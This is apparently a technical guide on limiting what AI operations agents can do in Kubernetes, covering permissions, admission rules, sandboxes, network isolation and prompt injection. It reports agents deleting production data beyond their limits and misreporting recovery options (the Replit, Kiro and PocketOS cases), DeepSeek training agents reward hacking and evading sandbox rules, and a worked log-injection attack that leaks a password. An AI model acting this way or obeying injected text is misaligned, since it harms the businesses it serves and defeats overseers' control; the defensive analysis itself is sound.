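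The replica-limit example in the Kubernetes guide to these policies names only Deployments, so an engineer who copied it would leave the second route open. A support case, Red Hat's *OPA Gatekeeper is not enforcing deployment replicas using oc or kubectl scale*, records this kind of gap: a customer had set a maximum, and the scaling command ignored it. Kyverno's *Restrict Scale* therefore checks both routes. The retailer's second policy does the same. It has the same match condition as the first, and these lines differ:

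```yaml
      resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale"]
  # ...
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      has(object.spec.replicas) &&
      object.spec.replicas >= 2 && object.spec.replicas <= 20
    message: "the agent must keep between 2 and 20 copies"
```

The "has" test rejects a request with no number in it. Kubernetes leaves the field out of a scale object when the number is zero, so a rule that accepts a missing number may accept a shutdown. Podala Narasimha published a sample policy to stop agents from scaling to zero. It covers both routes but accepts a missing number, and he reports no tests of it. His design also has a second check, at the gateway in front of the agent's tools, which would refuse the same request.

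As a side effect, the new rule stops the agent from restarting checkout if an engineer has raised it to 25 copies for a sale. A restart updates checkout's record, and the rule rejects updates when the number of copies is out of range. To allow the restart, the team would have to exempt updates that don't change that number.

With both policies bound, the agent's requests come out as follows:

| Request from the shop agent | RBAC | Admission rules | Outcome |
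|---|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout logs | Allows | Do not run | The agent gets the logs |
| Restart checkout | Allows | Accept | New pods, same software |
| Restart checkout with another image | Allows | Reject | No change |
| Set checkout to 6 copies | Allows | Accept | Right or wrong, depending on the database |
| Set checkout to 400 copies, by either route | Allows | Reject | No change |
| Set checkout to 2 copies during a sale | Allows | Accept | Customers cannot pay |
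| Delete the payment service | Refuses | Not reached | No change |
| Read the payment provider's key | Refuses | Do not run | The agent gets nothing |

### Changes that other software makes for the agent

Both policies identify the agent by its service account, so they don't apply to changes that another program makes on its behalf. The Kubernetes autoscaler, for example, adjusts the number of copies under its own identity. If the agent could edit the autoscaler's settings, it could raise the maximum to 400, and neither policy would apply when the autoscaler added copies. The role above prevents this by not giving the agent permission to edit those settings.

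Operators are a larger source of this problem. In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that manages an application automatically, for example by creating databases and backing them up. It reads a record of what the user wants and does the work with its own permissions, which are often much wider than the user's. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025), a large-scale study of operators, found that a user with access to one namespace could potentially make over 14% of them act in another. By the time the paper was submitted, developers had confirmed eight of the reported vulnerabilities, and seven had received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. An agent with write access to an operator's records could accidentally make the operator act in another namespace.

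In *OperTraitors*, Yakim (2026) explains that operators often hold excessive access because developers grant wildcard permissions to make installation go smoothly. His team at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, released a tool that uses a language model to compare an operator's RBAC rules with its documented function and scores the difference. The team found abandoned components with excessive permissions in OperatorHub, a public catalogue. One audit led to the discovery of a flaw in IBM's Turbonomic platform with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Yakim expects the danger to grow as operators come to include language models, because a model might use permissions that a fixed program leaves idle. The same audit suits an agent. Before the retailer lets the shop agent write to an operator's records, it should find out what that operator can do elsewhere.

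### A permitted change that still does harm

Cutting checkout to 2 copies in the middle of a sale satisfies every rule so far. Podala Narasimha lists such actions among the risks that remain in his own design, since policy "cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise". But the company knows how many orders are coming in, and the retailer's rule doesn't use that information. A rule that takes the load into account might prevent such cuts and is worth testing.

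A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can read a parameter from another object on the cluster, though it cannot query a monitoring system. The retailer could run a small program that calculates the minimum number of copies every minute and writes it into such an object. Suppose each copy of checkout handles 100 orders a minute. During the sale, 900 orders arrive each minute, so the program writes a minimum of 9 and the API server rejects the request for 2 copies. On a quiet morning with 150 orders a minute, the minimum is 2, so the agent can save money by running fewer copies.

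This rule would have stopped the cut during the sale, but not one made five minutes before the sale began. At 7:55 p.m., with 150 orders a minute, a cut to 2 copies is within the limit. The sale starts at 8:00, and soon customers cannot pay. The retailer could add a calendar of sales to the calculation, which would cover planned rushes but not one that starts because a celebrity mentions a product.

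The rule also depends on a program that has to keep working. If the parameter object is missing, the platform team has to choose between refusing all the agent's scaling requests, perhaps in the middle of an incident, and allowing all of them. If the program crashes, the object keeps its old number, and the rule can't check the number's age because the rule language has no clock. The figure of 100 orders per copy also goes out of date whenever developers make checkout faster or slower. The agent must not be able to write to the object.

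He and Yu's broker addresses part of the timing problem by comparing the live system with the evidence behind an approval immediately before acting. A change that was reasonable when the policy service approved it can fail this check if the system has since changed. But the broker has no information about the sale at 8:00 either.

A simpler policy could avoid most of this by requiring the new number of copies to be at least as large as the old one, so the agent could add copies but never remove them. The autoscaler or an engineer would remove extra copies later. The retailer would pay for some idle copies, up to the limit of 20, but would need no load data to prevent the harmful cut. This is probably the better choice for a service that takes payments. The policy would still allow the opposite error, adding copies when the database is overloaded.

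### Budgets for actions

Admission rules check each request separately. If the shop agent wrongly blames checkout for a database fault, it can restart checkout every two minutes all night, and each restart will pass. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, because they don't need an attacker. His architecture limits how many changes each agent can make per period. It also has a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and calls a person after several failed repairs of the same object, several refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the signal that triggered it.

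These budgets are part of a larger design with seven layers: identity, authorisation and admission, isolated execution, network limits, checks on tool calls, protection of data, and detection. Podala Narasimha maps the layers against ten types of threat and finds that at least two address each one. The agent's pod has no connection to the API server and has to go through a gateway to separate tool servers, which hold the credentials. In production, reads are automatic, restarts and scaling need a person's approval, and deletion is impossible. Under these rules, the shop agent would have had to wait for an engineer to wake up and approve its fix for the slow checkout. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks stopped, delay or cost, so the coverage table shows only where he expects protection.

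Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, narrowed the agent's choices further and ran experiments. ARBITER is a control system for Kubernetes in which the planner, either fixed rules or a language model, never writes to the cluster. It receives a summary of the fault and returns one action from a list of four:

| Action | Largest change per action |
|---|---|
| Add copies of a service | 1 copy |
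| Give a service more processor time | A tenth of a processor core |
| Move a pod off a busy machine | 1 pod |
| Return to the previous image | No increase in capacity |

Ordinary code then checks the action against these budgets, the namespace's quota, the number of repairs in progress and any maintenance window. For the first two actions, it records the old state and restores it if the pods become unhealthy. No action removes copies, so the planner could not have requested the harmful cut during the sale. The action that restores an earlier image takes its target from the record of recent changes, so the planner doesn't need general permission to choose images.

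The authors tested it on a cluster of four machines. In ten runs they released a faulty image of a service. The version with fixed rules returned to the old image every time, after about 80 seconds on average, while the standard autoscaler either added copies of the faulty software or did nothing. In another test, users saw delays at the front of the application, but the cause was in a service behind it. Both the fixed rules and a Claude Sonnet model identified that service in all five runs. The shop agent got this kind of diagnosis wrong on the evening the database was overloaded.

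There is less evidence for the budgets themselves. The checks allowed 77 of 78 recorded language model outputs and denied one, which had asked for three copies where the limit was one. They also rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, such as a request to delete a namespace or to create 99 copies, which shows that the code enforces its list. The 77 approvals show that models usually stay within the list when the prompt describes it, but they are little evidence of whether the actions were sensible. The test software approved every plan that passed the checks, without human judgement, and most conditions had only five runs.

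A short list of permitted actions also limits what the agent can fix. For example, ARBITER could repair the overloaded database only by giving more resources to a service. That limit seems acceptable for the retailer at night, when the agent could otherwise take a large wrong action instead of a small one.

### From observation to autonomy

The retailer still has to decide when the agent should move from reading to writing. The InfoQ team used four phases. In the first, "shadow mode", the agent diagnoses real incidents and engineers review its answers only afterwards. In the second, it advises the engineer on call. In the third, it carries out low-risk repairs, such as restarting a pod, after an engineer approves each one. In the fourth, it resolves routine incidents alone and escalates incidents when its confidence is low or the repair is outside its scope.

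Results decide when the agent moves up:

| Move | Minimum sample | Accuracy or success | Safety | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow to advice | 100 incidents in at least 3 domains | Over 95% correct diagnoses | No attempts at unsafe actions | None |
| Advice to approved repairs | 150 incidents | Engineers agree with over 90% of diagnoses | No recommendations outside its scope | Engineers accept over 80% with minimal edits |
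| Approved repairs to autonomy | 100 approved repairs | Over 99% completed successfully | Under 1% reversed | Over 95% of escalations correct; operations lead and platform owner both sign off |

The agent goes back a phase if its accuracy over 30 days falls below 92%, if engineers have to reverse more than 2% of its repairs, or if it acts outside its scope. The same agent code runs in every phase. A promotion changes the role, the Vault policy and the network policy, and engineers review those changes before merging them. The phases are therefore an infrastructure control, because in shadow mode the agent has no write permission to misuse.

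The last promotion rests on less evidence than its 99% threshold suggests. To exceed 99% success over 100 repairs, an agent must have no failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of passing, or about 37%, and one that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance. If that second agent then makes 50 unsupervised repairs a week, it will fail about six or seven times a month.

The sample also contains only repairs that an engineer approved. The engineers presumably refused the worst proposals, and the third phase has no threshold for refusals. Once the agent works alone, it will carry out the proposals they would have refused. The retailer should count every proposal in the approval phase, including the refused ones, and work out what each would have done. It could also grant autonomy one action at a time, starting with restarts of the storefront, which are easy to reverse,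 and leaving payment until much later.

### Three cases of damage in production

Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what happens when an agent has more access than its task needs. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the production database during a code freeze, although he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, and the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones and working on a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin complained that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

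As Lemkin's complaint shows, no control enforced the freeze. It was only an instruction in a prompt, which the model could fail to follow, and the agent's credentials still worked on the production database. Giving the agent credentials only for a development database would have prevented the deletion, whether or not the model followed the instruction. It would not have prevented the false statement about the backup, because permissions don't control what an agent says.

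The second case happened at Amazon. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that in December 2025 engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. This caused a 13-hour interruption in one region in China to a service that shows customers their cloud costs. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Employees told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent act without intervention and that the outages involving AI tools were foreseeable.

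Amazon's explanation and the employees' criticism can both be true. The agent worked with an engineer's permissions, and nobody had decided what an agent should be able to do with them. A separate identity without the delete permission would have stopped this action. But if the job normally included recreating environments, removing the permission would have blocked legitimate work, and requiring a second person's approval would have been the better control. Amazon later said it had introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

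In April 2026 an agent found access that nobody had meant to give it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes car rental software, was using the coding tool Cursor, with a Claude model, in a test environment. By his account, the agent ran into a problem with credentials, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production data and its recent backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane said he had created the token to manage domain names and did not know it could delete volumes. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company carries out deletions that an authenticated user requests. Railway recovered the data and added a delay to that type of deletion. Other developers blamed Crane for leaving the token where the agent could read it and for having no separate backup.

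Giving this agent its own narrow identity would not alone have prevented the deletion, because the agent used a different credential from the one it was supposed to have. Either limiting the token to domain names or keeping the file out of the workspace would have made the deletion impossible. Crane could have kept the file out himself, but only Railway could have offered the narrower token.

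## Isolating an agent's code and network

Roles and admission rules apply only to requests that reach the API server. The shop agent's log-search scripts can also read files in the agent's pod, connect to other machines and exploit flaws in the operating system. The retailer therefore runs the scripts in a sandbox, a separate pod with no service account token. The harness fetches the logs with the agent's credentials, copies them into the sandbox and collects the script's output. The platform team still has to decide how to isolate the sandbox from the machine it runs on and which connections the sandbox may open.

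### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Programs make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, when they need to open a file, start a process or send data. In an ordinary container, these calls go to the machine's own kernel, which shows each container only its own files, processes and network connections. A flaw in that kernel can therefore let code in one container reach the others.

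An agent can also crash a shared kernel by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent searched every file on its system for a piece of text. When the search read one of the kernel's own files, it triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops every container that uses the same kernel.

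gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the machine. This second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of requests to the real one. A gVisor container starts almost as quickly as an ordinary one because nothing has to boot. However, programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and software that depends on unusual kernel features may fail.

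Kata Containers runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. Nearly all Linux software works in these pods, but Kubernetes' *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, a guide for Microsoft's Azure cloud, warns that they take noticeably longer to start. They also need a machine type that can run one virtual machine inside another, and the usual Kubernetes command for forwarding a port to a pod doesn't work with them.

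Amazon Web Services (AWS) removed the need for nested virtual machines on its cloud in November 2026. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that each pod can now have a virtual machine that runs beside the customer's rented machine instead of inside it. AWS claims near-native speed and charges nothing extra.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata virtual machine |
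|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that the agent's code uses | The machine's | gVisor's, which runs as a program on the machine | Its own |
| What an attacker has to defeat | The machine's kernel | gVisor, then usually the machine's kernel | The sandbox's kernel, then the virtual machine |
| Start-up | About a second for a pod | Similar | Noticeably slower |
| Compatibility | Most Linux software | Some programs run slowly or fail | Nearly all Linux software, on suitable machines |

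Virtual machines also use more memory than containers. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one machine, or 800 virtual machines of a similar lightweight type called Firecracker. It uses ordinary containers for most coding tasks but puts groups of them inside larger virtual machines. This protects the physical machine, although a kernel crash still affects every container in the group.

Superuser, a magazine about open-source infrastructure, reported in April 2026 on a panel about these choices. Janet Kuo, a Kubernetes maintainer at Google, said that agents that only summarise text may be fine in standard containers, while those that run generated code need strict sandboxing. Her distinction is sensible, though the panel's enthusiasm for virtual machines may partly reflect the presence of Kata's founder. gVisor is probably enough for the retailer's log searches, which use a few common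 tools. A virtual machine suits its coding agent better, because that agent installs and runs much more varied software.

### The Agent Sandbox project

Kubernetes can start a pod under any of these runtimes, and Agent Sandbox, which Google announced in *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025), creates, pauses and deletes the sandboxes. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes its main object, a Sandbox, as a single pod with a stable name and storage that survives restarts. Administrators can write templates for sandboxes, and users or programs can claim a sandbox without knowing how it is set up.

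The project also keeps pools of sandboxes already running. Starting a pod adds about a second, according to Kubernetes, a noticeable delay when an agent needs a sandbox mid-conversation. TechInformed's *Google launches Agent Sandbox for secure AI agents on Kubernetes* reported that pools on Google's cloud cut start-up time by up to 90%. Pools are even more useful with Kata because its pods start more slowly.

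Agent Sandbox relies on gVisor or Kata for isolation. The simplest example in its documentation doesn't specify a runtime, so on a typical cluster it creates an ordinary container, even though the resource is called a Sandbox. To prevent this, Kubernetes offers an admission policy that rejects any Sandbox that doesn't specify gVisor.

By late November 2026, Agent Sandbox's installation instructions used version 1.0.2, but its programming interface was still labelled "v1beta1", which in Kubernetes means that it may change. An earlier release candidate moved the interface from alpha to beta and could not convert existing objects, so users had to install it on a clean cluster. The retailer should therefore pin the version it uses and test each upgrade. Google Cloud offers a generally available managed version of Agent Sandbox. *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock,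 2026) reports that gVisor is moving to CNCF. It joined the foundation's programme for early-stage projects, which is also called the Sandbox.

### Closing the network and reopening parts of it

A separate kernel doesn't restrict where a program can send data. The sandbox for log searches needs no outside connections, since the harness delivers the logs. The retailer's coding agent does need some, because it downloads software packages. The platform team puts both kinds of sandbox in a namespace called "agent-code" and begins by denying all traffic:

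```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-all
  namespace: agent-code
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
```

The empty selector covers every pod in the namespace. The policy lists both incoming and outgoing traffic but has no rules allowing either, so it blocks everything. Another policy lets the harness connect to the sandboxes.

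Kubernetes stores these policies, but a network plugin has to enforce them. The Azure guide warns that a cluster without a policy engine silently ignores them.

Next, the team allows the coding agent to look up domain names and reach the package sites it needs. Standard network policies can identify a destination by pod labels, namespace or IP address range, but not by a domain name such as pypi.org, the main site for Python packages. Listing the site's IP addresses instead is unreliable because large sites change addresses and often share them with other sites.

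The network policy in the Azure guide allows encrypted web traffic to anywhere because it names port 443 without naming a destination. It therefore permits connections on that port to any website and to the Kubernetes API server, which the guide describes as out of reach.

A better solution is to send web traffic through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested domain name before it connects. The policy for the coding agent's sandboxes then needs to allow only name lookup and the proxy:

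```yaml
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: coding-agent
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
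          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress-proxy
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 3128}
```

METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes one such system. METR, a research group that tests AI models, uses it to run agents on Kubernetes. A sandbox starts with no internet access, and in the strict mode each group of tests lists the exact hosts it needs. Depending on the setup, the system checks hostnames with a proxy or with Cilium, a network plugin that can filter by domain. SSH and programs that ignore proxy settings cannot reach named hosts through the proxy.

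The team also keeps credentials out of the sandbox. In METR's system, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all calls to the model, and the sandbox has neither a key nor the address of the model service. If the agent needs a private file, the proxy can add the credential to requests that match a rule, so the agent can download the file without having the credential itself. METR warns that a site that repeats the request's headers in its reply would reveal the credential, so the rule should name the exact paths where the proxy may use it.

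Finally, the team blocks the cloud metadata address. On most clouds, a program can request information about its machine from 169.254.169.254, and the reply may include temporary credentials. These could give an agent the machine's permissions, which are often wider than its own. The deny-all policy should block this address, but a connection goes through if any network policy allows it, so a later policy that allows every internet address would also open the metadata address. Standard policies cannot override that permission. METR therefore uses a separate Cilium policy that blocks the address on the whole cluster, whatever a task's own settings allow.

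### How an allowed destination can pass data on

The coding agent can now reach only a few package sites, but it could still upload the retailer's source code to one of them. METR acknowledges that its network rules don't stop data from going to an allowed host. For most allowed hosts, its proxy limits this by accepting only read requests with almost nothing in the body, so an agent can download a project from GitHub but can't upload one. However, the path and headers of a read request can still carry data.

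Data can also leave a sandbox through name lookups, because the cluster's name server usually forwards lookups of outside names to servers on the internet, and those names can contain data. The proxy looks up the package sites itself, so the retailer can restrict the sandbox to looking up internal names. One of METR's configurations gives the sandbox placeholder addresses and leaves the real lookup to a proxy outside it.

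Some allowed services also fetch outside content on request. A package mirror keeps local copies of software, and many mirrors download a missing package from the internet. In an incident at OpenAI, a package service gave agents a way out of their isolated environment. A model API with web search can also give agents a way out, because the model developer's servers do the searching.

Shared files and helper programs create similar paths without using the network. Docker's *Security model* describes sandboxes for coding agents, which can share a store of "skills" (instructions and scripts). If one sandbox can write to the store, it can change what an agent in another sandbox later does, even if the second has read-only access. Some of the agent's tools may also run outside the sandbox with the host's permissions. Docker can let a sandbox request digital signatures without exposing the private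 keys, which prevents theft of the keys but doesn't stop an agent from signing something it shouldn't.

The platform team can look for these paths in four steps:

1. List everything that the sandbox can contact or change, including network addresses, shared folders, sockets and tools that run elsewhere.
2. For each item, find out whether it fetches data on request, stores data that others can read, or acts with permissions that the sandbox lacks.
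3. Add whatever lies behind those services and repeat the second step until the list stops growing.
4. Close or narrow each path that leads out of the sandbox, or record who accepted it and why.

For the coding agent, part of the result might look like this:

| Item within reach | Indirect path | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | It downloads missing packages from the internet | Serve only packages that the team has already approved |
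| Model API | Web search or file storage runs on the developer's servers | Let the harness make all calls to the model |
| Shared build cache | Another agent runs a file that this one stored | Give each task its own cache |
| Name server | It sends lookups to outside servers | Answer only internal names |
| Code review system | An automatic job runs the agent's changes with deployment credentials | Withhold those credentials until an engineer approves |

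The last path is easy to miss because its final step happens minutes after the agent has finished. The retailer can't close this path because the code review system needs to receive the agent's work. But the retailer can give the automatic job no more access than the sandbox has until somebody has read the change.

Someone who knows each service has to do the second step. The platform team knows how it configured the mirror, but perhaps only the ML team knows which tools run on the model developer's servers. The list also goes out of date when either team adds a service.

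### DeepSeek's rules against cheating during training

The retailer's rules limit the damage an agent can do, and DeepSeek uses similar rules to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task in a sandbox, software scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. A model that finds the answer to a programming task on the internet may therefore learn to look for answers instead of writing the program.

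DeepSeek's platform, DSec, has run all the company's training and testing of this kind from its V3.2 model to V4.1. One installation of about 160 machines handles roughly 3 million sandboxes a day. Huang and colleagues report that agents searched the platform's logs for leftover answers and tried to forge requests on its internal communication channels. Agents also scanned the network for mirrors and used a package service for the Go programming language to retrieve code from GitHub. Some installed newer versions of a software package that already contained the function they were supposed to write.

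DeepSeek responded with controls at several points:

| Control | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts and cleaned files | One account builds the task and another runs it; the platform removes leftover data in between | Reading reference answers from the build |
| File and socket rules | AppArmor, a Linux security feature, restricts the agent's processes even when they have administrator rights | Reading protected logs or forging internal requests |
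| Network rules | Small programs in the kernel allow only listed addresses, ports and protocols | Connecting to sites that the task does not need |

The training software sets network rules for each task and can change them between stages. For example, it could allow package downloads while the agent sets up its project, then block network access. This might also suit the retailer's coding agent. But if a task needs a package site throughout, a rule that filters by address can't distinguish a necessary package from one that contains the answer. The mirror itself would have to block certain packages or versions.

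The agents also tried to get around the new rules. After DeepSeek restricted access to files and sockets, one agent used a low-level file operation to try to reach protected contents. This damaged the filesystem's records and forced the filesystem to shut down.

It isn't clear how much these controls reduced cheating. The report's experiments test the platform's speed and use of resources but not its access controls, so there is no count of cheating before and after they were introduced, and no measure of how often the rules blocked legitimate work. Huang and colleagues say the controls "address only part of the problem" and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering kernel bugs.

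DSec is still a test of whether a platform can correct a fault in a model's behaviour. Blocking a website in ordinary use doesn't change the model, but blocking it during training can change what the model learns, because trying to fetch the answer no longer leads to a high score. A platform control can therefore keep a bad habit from growing stronger.

Blocking an agent's network access doesn't teach the model not to cheat. Suppose an agent tries to download the answer, fails, and then solves the task honestly. If the score depends only on the final program, training rewards everything the agent did, including the attempted download. The model may keep trying, and succeed later on a platform with weaker rules. DeepSeek could lower the score whenever the logs contain a blocked attempt, but its report doesn't describe doing so. The platform team would have to supply reliable logs, and the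 ML team would have to decide which attempts count as cheating. Lowering the score could also teach the model to cheat in ways that the logs miss.

To measure the effect on behaviour, DeepSeek could train two copies of a model, one with the access rules and one without, and give both a new test in which the shortcut is open. If the first copy used the shortcut less often, the rules would have changed its behaviour as well as blocking the shortcut during training. Without a result like this, DSec supports only the more modest claim that a platform can stop training from rewarding some kinds of cheating, which may make the model less inclined to cheat. The retailer's teams don't train their model, so for them the rules would only block shortcuts.

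### Checking the isolation before a run

Most of these controls can fail without producing an error. The sandbox may run in an ordinary container, or the cluster may ignore its network policy, and the agent's task will still run. The platform team needs several checks because each one covers only part of the setup.

| Check | What it confirms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An admission rule requires gVisor or Kata | The record requests that runtime | A pod created by a route the rule doesn't cover; a faulty runtime on the machine |
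| Compare the kernel inside the sandbox with the machine's | The code runs on a different kernel | Shared folders, sockets and open networks |
| Read the final network rules | The cluster stored the intended rules | A plugin that doesn't enforce them |
| Try forbidden connections from inside | The cluster blocks those connections | Destinations nobody tried; indirect paths; later changes |
| Read the proxy's log during the run | Which requests the proxy handled | Lost records; traffic that avoided the proxy; data hidden in normal requests |

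METR recommends checking the rules the cluster actually applies before sensitive runs, because templates and defaults can change the rules as written. It notes that the sandbox's own list of allowed domains is easy to misread. When METR's proxy handles the traffic, that list is empty and the real one is in the proxy's policy. METR also warns against assuming that gVisor is in use, because in standard mode a sandbox that names no runtime may run in an ordinary container.

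The most direct way to test the network rules is to try connections from inside the sandbox. The retailer can run a short script that tries to reach an outside website, the metadata address, the API server and another team's service. Those connections should all fail, but the script should also try an approved package site, which should work. Without that check, a sandbox with a broken network would pass the test. The script has to run in a sandbox with the same labels, runtime and machine type as the agent's, because each of these can change which rules apply.

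Even a direct test can give the wrong result. In one of METR's configurations, the proxy accepts a connection before it has reached the destination, so a scan would report every port as open. The retailer's script should therefore check for a reply from the real service. METR's system did not yet run this kind of test automatically before its evaluations. Such a test might have caught the problem at Anthropic, where a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet during security evaluations that were supposed to be simulations.

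During the run, the team should collect records from outside the sandbox. On the panel that Superuser covered, Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA asked whether anyone can trust an agent to report its own actions truthfully, and Kuo recommended keeping the logging system entirely separate. The proxy's log is separate, but METR warns that it can lose records.

The retailer can run the connection test automatically in every new sandbox before the agent starts. If a forbidden connection gets a reply, or the approved site doesn't answer, the harness deletes the sandbox and alerts the platform team. A new network policy could still open a path an hour later, so the retailer should also repeat the test during long tasks.

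## Containing the effects of injected instructions

Isolation limits where an agent's code can send data, but the agent still has to read text that outsiders may have written. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text for the agent to follow. The model's developer can make the model less likely to obey them, and the retailer's teams can limit the harm when it does, but neither alone can rule out the failure. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

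### An instruction in the checkout logs

The retailer's customers can add a delivery note to an order. If the order fails, checkout copies the note into its log. An attacker places an order and uses the note to tell the operations agent that every ticket about failed orders must include the full start-up log. Because of a faulty release, that log contains the password to the orders database. The agent opens its tickets in a queue that outside contractors can read, and the attacker has stolen a contractor's login.

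When checkout next slows down, the agent reads the logs, follows the note and opens a ticket containing the password. RBAC allows the read because the agent needs these logs for its job. The agent's role would block a request for a Kubernetes secret, but the agent never makes one. Admission policies don't run on reads, and the ticket goes to a separate system that the egress rules allow the agent to reach. The agent makes all of these requests on ordinary evenings too. As in the confused deputy problem, an attacker with no permissions has used the agent's.

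Injected instructions can also reach an agent through sources other than delivery notes. In KubeFM's October 2026 interview *Securing AI agents in Kubernetes*, the security consultant Andrew Martin points out that alerts, files and even a pod's name can now influence what an agent does. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) planted instructions in a code repository's files and ran an undefended agent on it ten times. The agent, which used OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 model, behaved unsafely in nine of the runs.

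The retailer could respond in four ways:

| Response | Who can do it | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore such text | The model's developer | Nothing, but attacks succeed less often | The retailer has to test and switch models |
| Filter text before the model reads it | The developer or the ML team | Nothing, but fewer attacks reach the model | False alarms and some delay |
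| Limit tools and their arguments | Both of the retailer's teams | The agent cannot make the calls that the policy excludes | Some legitimate work becomes impossible |
| Keep untrusted text from choosing actions | The ML team | Injected text cannot add a tool call to the plan | More computation, and a poor fit for open-ended tasks |

### How often injection succeeds

The best public evidence on model training comes from a public competition organised by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Gray Swan wrote the paper on it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) with staff from AI developers and from the British and American government institutes for AI testing. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, and 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the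 user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan turned the attacks that worked on several models into a benchmark. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the attacks' success rate against the model was 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. At fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in tasks where the agent operates a graphical interface, and none were in tasks where it calls tools, as the shop agent does. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

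A rate for one attempt can be converted into a rate for many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 63%. An attacker who can write to a log for free might well make that many. But the assumption of independence is a strong one, and the published results make it possible to check it:

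| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding tasks | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% (27 of 40 scenarios) |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In all three cases, the formula predicts more successes than the testers found, because some attempts were harder than others. In the coding test, all 200 attempts failed in 13 scenarios, while about 4% succeeded on average in the other 27. The retailer doesn't know which kind of scenario its agent resembles. An attacker who learns from each failure could also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

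The rates depend even more on the attacker. The coding test used Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and ran it on the same 40 scenarios, and the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic calls this a stress test because the program had been trained on the scenarios it was scored on and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually know less about their target, and repeated attempts may expose them. Still, a low rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well an agent would resist an attacker who has time to prepare for it.

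Suppliers are difficult to compare because they publish different information about injection attacks. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score for known attacks on connectors, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A retailer choosing a model would have to test the candidates itself, using delivery notes and tickets like its own.

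### Filtering what the agent reads

Anthropic also runs probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With the stronger version of Shade, the probes cut the success rate of attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. However, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. The probes would slow down a persistent attacker but rarely keep them out, though the extra failed attempts would give the retailer more chances to notice the attack.

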